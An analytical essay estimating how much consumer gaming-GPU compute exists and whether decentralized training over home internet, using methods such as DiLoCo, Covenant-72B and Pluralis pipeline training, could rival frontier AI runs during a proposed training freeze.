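The RTX 5090 is Nvidia's top gaming card, and the RTX 4090 is its predecessor. The B300 is a newer data-center chip than the H100, and by early 2026 it accounted for most of the AI computing power Nvidia was selling. The figures for the gaming cards come from Nvidia's description of their chips, and the figures for the H100 and B300 come from its published specifications.

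| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 165 | 210 | 990 | about 2,500 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 24 | 32 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,008 | 1,792 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Link to other chips (gigabytes per second, both directions together) | 64 | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Power (watts) | 450 | 575 | 700 | 1,400 |
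| Price | $1,600 | $2,000 | about $25,000 | $38,000–49,000 |

One H100 is therefore as fast as 4.7 RTX 5090s or six 4090s, and one B300 is as fast as twelve 5090s.

Nvidia advertises the 5090 at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, 16 times the speed in the table. That rating is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that half of them are zeros the chip can skip. It is a reasonable guide to running some finished models, but not to ordinary training.

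Nvidia's chips do most AI arithmetic in Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers and add up the products. Training usually requires 32-bit sums to keep rounding errors from building up. When multiplying 16-bit numbers, the 5090 reaches 419 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit sums but only half that with 32-bit sums, while the H100 is equally fast with both.

Gaming cards have enough memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, for the arithmetic they can do. The 5090 has less bandwidth than the H100, but it also does less arithmetic per second. It can read one byte for every 117 FLOP, compared with one for every 295 on the H100.

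The links between chips are a bigger problem. An H100 exchanges data directly with the others in its server, and B300s usually come in racks of 72 that work almost like one large chip. Nvidia dropped the connector for direct links between gaming cards after the RTX 3090, so a 4090 or 5090 has only the slot that connects it to the rest of the computer. That slot is fairly fast, but most homes don't have a second card to exchange data with.

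Gaming cards also use more electricity than data-center chips for the same amount of computation. Per watt, an H100 does about four times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a 5090, and a B300 about five times as much. The 5090 came out more than two years after the 4090 but is no more efficient by this measure, since it is 27% faster and draws 28% more power. A 5090 running at full power all year would use about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly half of what an average American home uses.

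Consumer cards are cheaper to buy, though. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* gives the 5090's launch price as $1,999, and Digital Trends' *The RTX 4090 is more popular on Steam than any AMD GPU* puts the 4090 at $1,600. Epoch AI derives an average H100 price of $25,000 from a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that four million chips of that generation had brought in $100 billion. At those prices, H100s cost about 2.6 times as much as 5090s for the same 16-bit speed. The 5090's price advantage over the B300 is smaller, and it disappears once a 5090 costs around $3,600.

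### Why a 5090 holds only two billion parameters

Training normally mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. For each parameter, the card stores:

- a 16-bit working copy, which takes 2 bytes
- the latest correction to it, also in 16 bits, which takes another 2
- a more exact 32-bit copy, because many corrections are too small to change a 16-bit number, which takes 4
- two running averages of past corrections, in 32 bits, which take 8

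That makes 16 bytes, so a 5090 can hold

32 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 16 bytes per parameter = 2 × 10⁹ parameters.

During training, a 4090 can hold a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and an H100 can hold 5 billion. A rack of 72 B300s could hold about 1.3 trillion. Models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token have the same limit, because the unused parameters still have to be stored.

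Two billion is also too optimistic because it leaves no room for activations, the intermediate results that the model produces while reading text. The computer needs them afterward to work out the corrections. For a model of this size, the activations for one 4,000-token passage commonly take 8 or 9 gigabytes.

The simplest remedy is to discard most of the activations and recompute them when needed. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to process the text and four to compute the corrections to the parameters. Recomputing the activations means processing the text twice, which raises the total to eight FLOP, a third more computation.

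Storing the running averages in 8 bits instead of 32 saves six bytes per parameter and raises the limit to 3.2 billion parameters. This slows training only slightly, but the lower precision can make it less stable.

A program can also move the exact copies and running averages into the computer's main memory and let the ordinary processor update them. The card then needs only four bytes per parameter, so a model with 6 billion parameters would take up 24 of the 5090's 32 gigabytes, leaving some room for activations. Each update might take the processor a few seconds, which adds little time if the card spends most of a minute processing 100,000 tokens between updates. But this arrangement needs 72 gigabytes of main memory, and few people have that much. In September 2026, only about 0.5% of the computers in a survey by Steam (2026), the largest online store for PC games, had more than 64 gigabytes.

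Someone could try to train a 100-billion-parameter model on one machine by keeping most of it on a solid-state drive. Each update would require reading and rewriting about 1.2 terabytes, which takes around six minutes on a fast drive. Pretraining would also wear out the drive, because it takes many thousands of updates and manufacturers typically rate a two-terabyte consumer drive for about 1,200 terabytes of writing, enough for a thousand. The alternative is to split the model among at least 50 graphics cards, which then have to exchange data constantly.

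### The card-year

A card-year is the training that one card could do by working continuously for a year. Large training runs in data centers often get about 40% of their chips' nominal speed. If a 5090 did as well, a year would yield

2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is enough to train a respectable small language model, with one billion parameters, on about 440 billion tokens. In a year, a 4090 would do about four fifths as much training, and an H100 almost five times as much.

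| Training run | FLOP | RTX 5090 card-years |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for human-level, brain-like AI | 2 × 10²² | 8 |
| The most that MIRI's agreement would allow | 10²⁴ | 380 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,500 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7,600 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 |
| Largest run of late 2026, extrapolated | 4 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 million |

The figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a rough outside estimate. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so the last row is an even rougher estimate, based on the assumption that the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year after Grok 4. The true figure could easily be half or twice that.

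Byrnes expects one gaming card to train his brain-like AI in many months, but by this calculation a 5090 would need nearly eight years, or about four if the method worked with 8-bit numbers. If he is right about the algorithm, underestimating the time would hardly matter, because eight cards could finish in a year and plenty of hobbyists could afford that many.

For ordinary language models, the table shows that the later a freeze begins, the more computing home machines would need to match the frontier. They would have needed 190,000 card-years if training had halted when Grok 4 came out, and would need about eight times as many if it halted in late 2026.

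These numbers assume that the cards never wait for one another and that owners never turn them off or use them for games. If owners lent their cards for only eight hours a night, the organizers would need three times as many. Shorter deadlines also require more cards. Finishing a run the size of Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 690,000 cards, even if all of them ran day and night.

### How many capable cards people own

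Nvidia doesn't publish sales of each gaming card, so the best public guide is Steam's monthly hardware survey. In September 2026, Steam found the RTX 5090 in 0.38% of the computers surveyed, the 4090 in 0.65%, and the 3090, an older card with 24 gigabytes of memory, in 0.32%.

The Steam survey counts only users who agree to take part, and the mix of participants changes from month to month. In September 2025, the share using Simplified Chinese jumped by more than seven points, which probably helped push the midrange RTX 5070 up to 5.86%. By November the card's share had fallen to 3.68%, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*. The most powerful cards seem less affected. In November, the RTX 5090 was at 0.34% and the RTX 4090 at 0.82% (Steam, 2025).

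The survey also reports graphics card memory, but those figures are hard to believe. The share of cards with 24 gigabytes rose from 2.2% in November 2025 to 5.5% in September 2026, even though the models known to have that much became less common. The share with 16 gigabytes fell by more than nine points in November 2026 alone. TechPowerUp suspects a reporting bug, so estimating memory from counts of card models is safer.

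Converting the survey's percentages into numbers of cards means guessing how many computers the survey represents. Steam had about 132 million monthly users in 2021 and has grown since, so 150 million computers is a plausible guess. That implies about 570,000 RTX 5090s, 980,000 4090s and 480,000 3090s. Adjusted for speed, these two million cards equal about 1.5 million 5090s, or 320,000 H100s. The estimate could easily be off by a third, and it probably misses many cards that people bought for AI work and never used for games.

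The RTX 5080, the next model down, makes up 1.89% of the survey, which would mean about 2.8 million cards. Together they are as fast as the 5090s, 4090s and 3090s combined, but each has only 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold at most a billion parameters in training.

An estimate for all gaming computers has to be cruder. Nvidia has said that people own more than 100 million PCs and workstations with its RTX chips. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues cite this figure in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* and assume that an AI-capable PC averages 150 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. Nvidia's recent gaming cards do these operations four times as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic used in training, so that rate corresponds to about 37 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. That seems about right for the midrange cards most gamers own. A hundred million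 such computers would equal about 3.8 million H100s.

### Compared with data centers and with Plan A

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, measured by 8-bit speed. The total must be considerably higher by now, since Nvidia and its competitors have kept selling chips rapidly. The compute of all RTX computers together is equal to about a quarter of the world's data-center compute in early 2026, and that of the 5090s, 4090s and 3090s to about 2%.

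Dunnmon and colleagues estimate a larger share. They calculate that some 70 million AI-capable PCs and Macs in the United States could add 30 to 40% to the country's capacity for running models. Their estimate uses 8-bit speed, which is a fair measure for answering everyday questions with a small model on a laptop but overstates what home machines could add to training. An H100 does 8-bit operations only twice as fast as 16-bit ones, while gaming cards do them four times as fast, so switching to 16-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the share. Many of the machines they count are also thin laptops that would be of little use for training large models.

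But to reach the frontier, home machines would only have to match the chips used for a single training run, which are a small part of the world's data-center total. Companies spread the rest over many other jobs, such as answering users and testing ideas. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 320,000 H100s for a year at 40% of nominal speed, or 2% of the early 2026 total. It would also occupy every 5090, 4090 and 3090 in the Steam estimate for a year. A run the size of Grok 4 would need only about one in eight of them.

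Plan A estimates that training a frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which is roughly consistent with the numbers here. At 40% of nominal speed, 100 million RTX computers could do about 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, so the extrapolated late-2026 run would need about 8.5% of them. Phones and ordinary computers might double the total in theory, though phones overheat under sustained work and have very little spare memory. Using 5 to 10% of that larger total for a year would provide between 4.7 × 10²⁷ and 9.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Plan A's range is enough for the run if poor connections waste no more than about half of the computation, but much too low if they waste nine tenths.

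Organizers could do the run with about 8.5 million typical RTX computers, or around two million if they recruited only owners of the best cards. Either number would be enormous for a secret project, but even the larger one is dozens of times smaller than the hundreds of millions of machines in Alexander's argument about secrecy. That argument therefore has a smaller margin than it seems to.

The smaller group also has an advantage in memory. In Steam's November 2025 survey, before the memory figures became so erratic, the most common amount on a graphics card was 8 gigabytes. An 8-gigabyte card can hold only half a billion parameters in training, so 8.5 million of them would be much harder to organize than two million cards with 24 or 32 gigabytes.

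### Supply in 2026, and what a freeze might change

For now, the AI boom is limiting the supply of gaming cards. The 5090's chip is 750 square millimeters, and the H100's is slightly larger. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both with closely related processes. Nvidia charges about $25,000 for the H100 and launched the 5090 at $2,000, so it has a strong incentive to favor data centers when manufacturing capacity is short. According to Epoch AI, data-center products have brought in more than 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024.

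Memory is the tighter constraint. The same few companies make the memory for gaming cards and the faster kind for AI chips, and one B300 has as much memory as nine 5090s. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) attributes the pressure on the gaming market to AI's demand for memory. Prices have risen for cheaper cards too. In October, *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam* (Murtaza, 2026) reported that the RTX 5070 sells for far more than its official price of $550. Nvidia's partners have even brought back the RTX 3060, a card from 2021. TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth* attributes its return to demand from AI data centers.

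Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million desktop graphics cards in the second quarter of 2026, the most since early 2022, and sales of expensive models rose along with their prices. Peddie, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, suspects that people hurried to buy because they expected prices to go even higher. Shipments fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter, while shipments of data-center boards grew by 29%, according to Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*.

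Peddie now expects the market for desktop cards to shrink by 9.1% a year until 2028. A year earlier, *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) forecast a decline of only 0.7% a year, so the new forecast may also be revised. If sales do fall, the number of cards in use may not, because people keep old cards for years, but the stock of cards good enough for training would grow more slowly.

A freeze could reverse this. If an American construction moratorium left Nvidia with unsold data-center chips, the company would probably find buyers abroad at first, but the Sanders bill would also ban exports to countries without comparable laws. TSMC and the memory makers would then have spare capacity, and the obvious use for it is gaming cards. Cards would get cheaper, and Nvidia could afford to put more memory on them. A training halt might have a weaker effect, since companies could still buy chips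 to run existing models.

The computing power of consumer cards could grow a lot. Manufacturers ship about 47 million desktop cards a year, most of them far slower than a 5090. If one in ten were as good as a 5090, each year's sales would add the equivalent of a million H100s, three times the total for all the 5090s, 4090s and 3090s in the Steam estimate. Few gamers want a 575-watt card at any price, but gamers might well want the same speed and memory in a later card that used less power.

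Over a longer period, a freeze could also make new generations of gaming cards arrive later or improve less, because data-center sales largely pay for the development of their Tensor Cores and manufacturing processes. But the surplus would come first, probably within a year or two. A strict data-center freeze could therefore bring the doubling of consumer hardware production that Plan A warns about years before the mid-2030s.

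## Training a model over home internet connections

A surplus of cheap gaming cards would mostly end up in separate homes, so anyone training one large model on them would have to use ordinary internet connections. Several companies have trained models over the internet, and Epoch AI concludes from their methods that slow connections probably won't prevent even a frontier-sized run. But the largest of the companies' runs used data-center chips, which have far more memory than gaming cards.

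In ordinary training, the nodes average their corrections after every batch so that their copies of the model stay identical. Epoch AI worked out how long this would take at home for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in about 235,000 batches. People can typically upload about 60 megabits per second from home. At that speed, exchanging 32-bit corrections after a single batch would take

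2 × 671 × 10⁹ parameters × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 8 days.

The factor of two accounts for each node sending its corrections and then receiving the average. Repeating this exchange 235,000 times would take about 5,000 years, not counting the training itself. If each exchange were limited to ten minutes, the nodes could train a model with at most about 600 million parameters.

### Training separately and averaging the results

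Low-communication training gets around this by letting the copies differ for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every node starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of batches, called inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node calculates how far its parameters have moved since the round began.
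4. The nodes exchange these changes and average them.
5. In the outer step, every node returns to the copy it started the round with and applies the average change to it. All the nodes now have the same new model, and the next round begins.

In its simplest form, the outer step is

new model = old model + α × average change,

where α controls how much of the average to apply. With α = 1, the new model is just the average of all the copies.

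In the DiLoCo experiments, nodes could take up to 500 inner steps per round with only a small loss in performance. That would cut Epoch AI's estimate of 5,000 years to about ten. Developers of larger models have used fewer steps, because the copies drift further apart the longer they train alone. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, used 100 inner steps per round, and Covenant-72B, a later, larger model from Covenant AI, used 30.

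Developers can also shrink the updates by rounding each number to fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 4 would reduce the ten years to about 15 months. Another way to shrink them is to send only the largest changes. A node can save what it leaves out and add it to its next update, so that a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent.

Covenant-72B combined both methods, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe. Each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each of those took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. The average cost per parameter was therefore

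64 ÷ 4,096 × 14 bits ≈ 0.22 bits,

which is 146 times less than sending every change at 32 bits.

Nodes can also communicate while they compute. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then waited seven or eight minutes for the exchange to finish. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, which could avoid most of that wait. With 4-bit updates, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

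Epoch AI estimates that better compression would have let INTELLECT-1's organizers train a model eight times larger, using 64 times as much computation, over the same connections. Overlapping communication with computation might have doubled the model's size again and quadrupled the computation. Together, these changes would bring the training run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a bit less than was used to train GPT-4. Nobody has yet tried both techniques together at that scale.

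### Every participant needs the whole model

DiLoCo reduces how often nodes communicate, but each node still has to hold and train a complete copy of the model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) points out that this rules out training a model whose parameters and running averages don't fit on a participant's machine. Even with heavy use of main memory, an RTX 5090 can train a model of only about six billion parameters. A copy of Covenant-72B takes up about 1.15 terabytes during training, the combined memory of 36 of these cards. A copy of the model in Epoch AI's example would need more than 330 cards.

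Small models can be trained over home internet connections. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early project in which volunteers with consumer hardware, each with a copy of the whole model, finished a run in 22 days. The same run would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s, data-center chips from 2017.

The organizers of larger runs have turned to data-center chips. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 nodes with eight H100s each, and training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The model was weak even for its time. According to Lidin and colleagues, it scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model from 2023 that used about 40% more computation, scored 41.7%. On Epoch AI's own measure of capability, however, INTELLECT-1 roughly matched a conventionally trained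 model that used similar computation at around the same time.

Consilience 40B, from the company Nous Research, was larger but did worse. After training on 1.2 trillion tokens, a version from its first run scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

Covenant-72B is a much better model. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. When it came out in March 2026, it was the largest model pretrained over the internet. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly ahead of LLaMA-2-70B's 65.6%, although LLaMA-2-70B did better on several tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the two models were trained on different text. Developers in 2026 also had better training text available than Meta had in 2023, so these scores could hide some performance loss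 from training over the internet.

Anyone with at least eight B200s could join the Covenant run without approval. B200s are data-center chips a little older than the B300, and a server with eight of them is very expensive. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 17 in each round. The organizers checked whether samples of the submitted updates improved the model on a small amount of text, and rejected the ones that looked faulty or copied. This worked well enough for strangers to train a model together.

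The participants' internet connections were probably also much faster than a typical home's. Lidin and colleagues report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, with each node limited to downloading 500 megabits per second and uploading 110. At 0.22 bits per parameter, one update is about two gigabytes, and each participant had to download updates from up to 19 others. Downloading 19 updates at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The reported 70 seconds is plausible if the limit applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips, for a total of about 4 gigabits per second. Over a typical home connection, the exchange might have taken more than half as long as the training, unless the organizers found a way to overlap the two.

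### Splitting the model among home machines

To train a large model on gaming cards, organizers would have to divide it among machines. A language model is a stack of layers, so each machine can take a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The first machine processes a passage and sends its activations to the machine with the next stage, and this continues until the last machine compares the model's predictions with the real text. The error signal then travels back through the same machines, and each one adjusts its own layers. With this method, called pipeline training, each machine needs to store only its own stage.

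The machines in a pipeline exchange activations instead of corrections to the parameters. How much they send depends on the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Doubling the width doubles the data passing between two machines but roughly quadruples the computation each machine does, so a wider model needs less bandwidth for the same computation. "SWARM Parallelism", a 2023 paper on pipeline training with unreliable machines, calls this the square-cube law.

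SWARM's supporters were optimistic early on. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) said there was no fundamental technical obstacle to training large models on scattered consumer hardware. His evidence included a 1.3-billion-parameter model that took only about twice as long to train over 200-megabit connections. He thought people could already train trillion-parameter models this way by adding layers. Long works at Pluralis Research, a company that wants to build such networks.

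Pluralis has since reduced the traffic much further with a method called Protocol Models. Its latest large run, Pluralis-8B, shows why this was necessary. The model has a width of 5,120, so sending the activations for one 4,096-token passage at 32 bits would take

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits,

or more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second. The machines needed only about 0.3 seconds to compute their part, so they would have spent most of their time waiting. Pluralis instead designed the layers so that their combined output for each token always lies in a space of about 51 dimensions, which all the machines know in advance. A machine then sends 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the next machine can reconstruct the full activations exactly. This restricts what the layers can compute. The 8.6 billion parameters that Pluralis trained stand in for about 12 billion in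 an unrestricted model.

In 2025 Pluralis used an earlier version of this system to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model over a volunteer network. Many machines held copies of the same stage and had to exchange compressed corrections at every training step. Waiting for these exchanges became the main bottleneck.

Pluralis-8B's machines exchanged much less data. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which copies of the same stage train separately and average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. The machines do this averaging in the background, as in Streaming DiLoCo.

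The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. Training on 500 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, roughly half as much as INTELLECT-1. In all, 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at any time. They joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training recovered without intervention even after many left at once. Per unit of nominal computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable run on H100s in a data center.

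Avraham and colleagues judged the model by its training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss ended at 2.41 and stayed slightly higher than in a shorter data-center run used for comparison. The comparison model had the same restrictions on its layers and averaged its copies in the same way, so the small gap reflects the slow and unreliable machines and does not include any harm from the compression.

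### How much of the Pluralis run was at home

Pluralis-8B is the best evidence so far that people could train a fairly large model on gaming cards, but few gamers could have joined. Participants needed a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a 200-megabit connection. Very few gaming PCs have 80 gigabytes of main memory. The median participant had 504 gigabytes of main memory and a 703-megabit download speed, which seems much more like a rented server than a gaming PC.

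Over the whole run, 55% of the participating machines had gaming cards, either RTX 4090s or 5090s. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-center chip. By late June, the share of connected machines with gaming cards had fallen to about 40%, and the L40S had become the most common card.

Pluralis also supplied a lot of the computing power. Its machines ran the first and last stages, which accounted for 30% of the network's nominal speed. It kept four more machines in each of the five middle stages, and only Pluralis machines did the averaging. If its middle-stage machines were as fast as the others, the company provided more than half of the total.

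Upload speed would be another problem for most households. Avraham and colleagues calculated that a participant would need to send and receive between 113 and 186 megabits per second at busy times, depending on the precision of the numbers exchanged. When they simulated connections of 50 and 100 megabits per second, averaging failed more often. Epoch AI's figure for a typical home connection, 60 megabits per second, falls between those two speeds. In the real run, bandwidth above 200 megabits per second made no difference. Machines with longer network delays processed less text, but they also tended to have slower graphics cards, so the delays may explain only part of the difference.

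| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| FLOP | 6 × 10²² | about 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Same computation in RTX 5090 card-years | 23 | 180 | 12 |
| Outside participants' hardware | H100s | B200s | gaming and workstation cards, L40S |
| Who held the whole model | every participant | every participant | no outside participant |

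The card-years in the table are small enough that a few hundred hobbyists with RTX 5090s could supply the computation for any of these models in a year. All three runs are tiny compared with frontier training runs. Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computation that went into Grok 4, and roughly one part in 8,000 of that extrapolated for the largest run of late 2026.

Avraham and colleagues argue that their method should get easier as models grow, because of the square-cube law, and that network delays should matter less because each machine would compute for longer between messages. But this assumes each machine can hold a larger stage. In Pluralis-8B, a middle stage had only about 0.9 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need about 1,100 stages of that size, compared with seven in the Pluralis run. At the speeds of that run, a passage would take nearly eight minutes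 just to reach the last stage.

The machines could work on other passages in the meantime, so a long pipeline wouldn't necessarily leave them idle, but it would make coordination harder. Pluralis already needed 745 programs to route passages through seven stages, and Avraham and colleagues expect the routing work to grow with the number of stages. Filling each 5090 with six billion parameters would cut the pipeline to around 170 stages, but new participants would take longer to download their part of the model. The square-cube law also helps less with models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, because each machine does less computation per parameter it stores while the activations it sends stay the same size.

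Toth and Oprisa propose BlockTrain, a method that avoids the long chain of messages. Each machine trains its block of layers on a separate task, recovering the correct text from a version with a certain amount of noise added. The blocks work together only when someone uses the finished model. In a small test on short pieces of Wikipedia text, the result was nearly as good as an ordinary model, with a loss of 1.36 compared with about 1.32, but the test ran on a single machine. In simulations of slow networks, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of updates arrived in time. It is far too early to know whether the method would work for a large language model.

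### The extra computation that scattered nodes need

Even if every machine stays busy, training many copies separately wastes some of the work. According to Epoch AI, going from one DiLoCo node to eight has about the same effect on the model as cutting its training computation by a factor of 1.5. Suppose every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5. The penalty for N nodes is then

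1.5^(log N ÷ log 8),

which comes to about six for 10,000 nodes. A network that large would need about six times as much computation as a data center to train an equally good model.

Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and there is little evidence for it. The comparison it is based on goes up to only eight nodes. INTELLECT-1 used at most 14 nodes, Covenant-72B combined at most 20 updates per round, and Pluralis-8B had about 16 copies of most stages. Nobody has tested the penalty with hundreds or thousands of full copies of a large model.

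It could grow faster than the formula suggests. A participant in the Covenant run processed about 12 million tokens per round. With 10,000 participants doing the same, the run's entire 1.1 trillion tokens would last only nine rounds, and each copy would take fewer than 300 inner steps, whereas Covenant-72B took more than 100,000. A frontier model would be trained on many more tokens, which would allow more steps. The organizers could also give each participant smaller batches, but participants would then finish them sooner and have to communicate more often.

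Covenant's way of exchanging updates wouldn't work at that scale either. With 10,000 participants, each would have to download about 20 terabytes per round. The organizers would need to combine the updates on servers first, or have participants combine them in groups and pass on the results.

In a network of gaming cards, each complete copy of the model counts as one node. If a copy took 500 cards, two million cards would hold 4,000 copies, and the formula would give a penalty of about five. A bigger model reduces this penalty somewhat, because the same cards hold fewer copies.

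The extrapolated largest run of late 2026 would take 1.5 million RTX 5090 card-years if the cards reached 40% of their nominal speed and wasted no work. The machines in Pluralis-8B's middle stages reached only about 20%, partly because Pluralis kept spares there in case others left. At that speed, and with a sixfold penalty, the run would take about 18 million card-years. That would take all the 5090s, 4090s and 3090s in the Steam estimate about 12 years, or the world's roughly 100 million RTX computers one year if all of them could take part.

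Together, these losses come to a factor of 12. Plan A's estimate of 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers allows for a factor of only about two, so it may be much too low. Better methods could reduce the losses, and the losses would matter less if a halt had begun earlier. With the same losses, a run the size of Grok 4 would take about 2.3 million card-years, which the best cards could finish in a year and a half.

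### Improving a model that already exists

A home network could start with an open-weight model and train it further. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a system for doing this on consumer cards with connections of a few hundred megabits per second. It compresses both the activations that pass between stages and the corrections that copies of a stage exchange. The system trained more than 40 times faster than one without compression on the same slow connections, and the resulting models were at least as good. This speedup doesn't mean that a home network could keep up with a data center.

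Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than the training described above, because most of the machines only have to run the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized reinforcement-learning run that Epoch AI found as of December 2025, used more than 800 nodes to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Training nodes send out the latest version of the model, and the other nodes use it to make several attempts at each problem. The training nodes then adjust the model toward the attempts that scored above the average for their problem.

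The nodes making the attempts upload text instead of corrections to billions of parameters. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a 60-megabit connection uploads in a few thousandths of a second. A full set of 16-bit corrections for the same model would be 64 gigabytes and take more than two hours to upload.

The nodes have to download new versions of the model, but a slow download doesn't have to stop them, because they can keep working with a version that is typically two to five updates old. If a node drops out, only its unfinished attempts are lost.

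INTELLECT-2 also discarded every group of attempts that had all scored the same, because the model could learn nothing from them. It therefore had to generate more attempts for each update, and the nodes that generated them used four times as much computation as the training nodes.

Gaming cards are relatively good at generating text because speed usually depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and bandwidth is where they trail the H100 by less. An RTX 5090 could also hold a 4-bit version of QwQ-32B in about 16 gigabytes of memory. The H100 has more memory for generating many attempts at once, so its advantage would be larger than its lead in bandwidth.

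Home machines could therefore do about four fifths of the computation in a run like INTELLECT-2. The remaining fifth would still need nodes that can train the whole model, which takes about 500 gigabytes of fast memory for 32 billion parameters. The 16 H100s that MIRI's agreement would leave unsupervised have more than twice that. If they ran at 40% of their nominal speed for a year, and home machines did four times as much computation generating attempts, the whole run would total about 10²⁴ FLOP. That equals MIRI's limit for training a model from scratch and is ten times its limit for further training of an existing one.

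This would be much harder with models near the frontier. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4-bit precision, so just running it would require about 16 RTX 5090s with fast connections between them. Prime Intellect moved its next, larger reinforcement-learning run, INTELLECT-3, back to a centralized cluster.

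## Recruiting millions of machines, and whether it could be hidden

However the organizers divided the work, they would need a great many computers owned by other people. Allowing for the estimated losses from using home networks, matching Grok 4's training run would take about 2.3 million RTX 5090s running for a year, and matching the largest run of late 2026 would take about 18 million. No volunteer project has come close to either number. Paid owners did once run around 20 million graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, though most of those cards were much slower than a 5090.

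### What volunteers gave Folding@home

Folding@home borrows volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, which helps researchers look for drugs. At the start of 2020 it had about 30,000 devices. Then it turned to the virus that causes COVID-19, and more than 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks. Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* puts the peak at over 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores.

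Epoch AI uses this peak to estimate what volunteers could do for AI. The project reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. In 100 days, that speed would yield

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or about as much as GPT-4 took. By the end of 2025, the largest data center could do more than 20 runs of that size every month, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

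The estimate for Folding@home is probably too high. The project reports two speeds, one for the operations its machines perform and one for the operations ordinary processors would need to do the same job. In March 2020 the first was 768 × 10¹⁵ per second and the second was about twice that, according to AnandTech's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020). The famous totals above 2 × 10¹⁸ use the second measure, as a participant explained in the project's forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!*. Halving the speed would halve the size of Epoch AI's training run. The project also counted a machine as active if it had returned any work in the previous 50 days, so the machines were never all running at once. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn against translating the project's raw speed into AI training at all, because the two kinds of work are so different.

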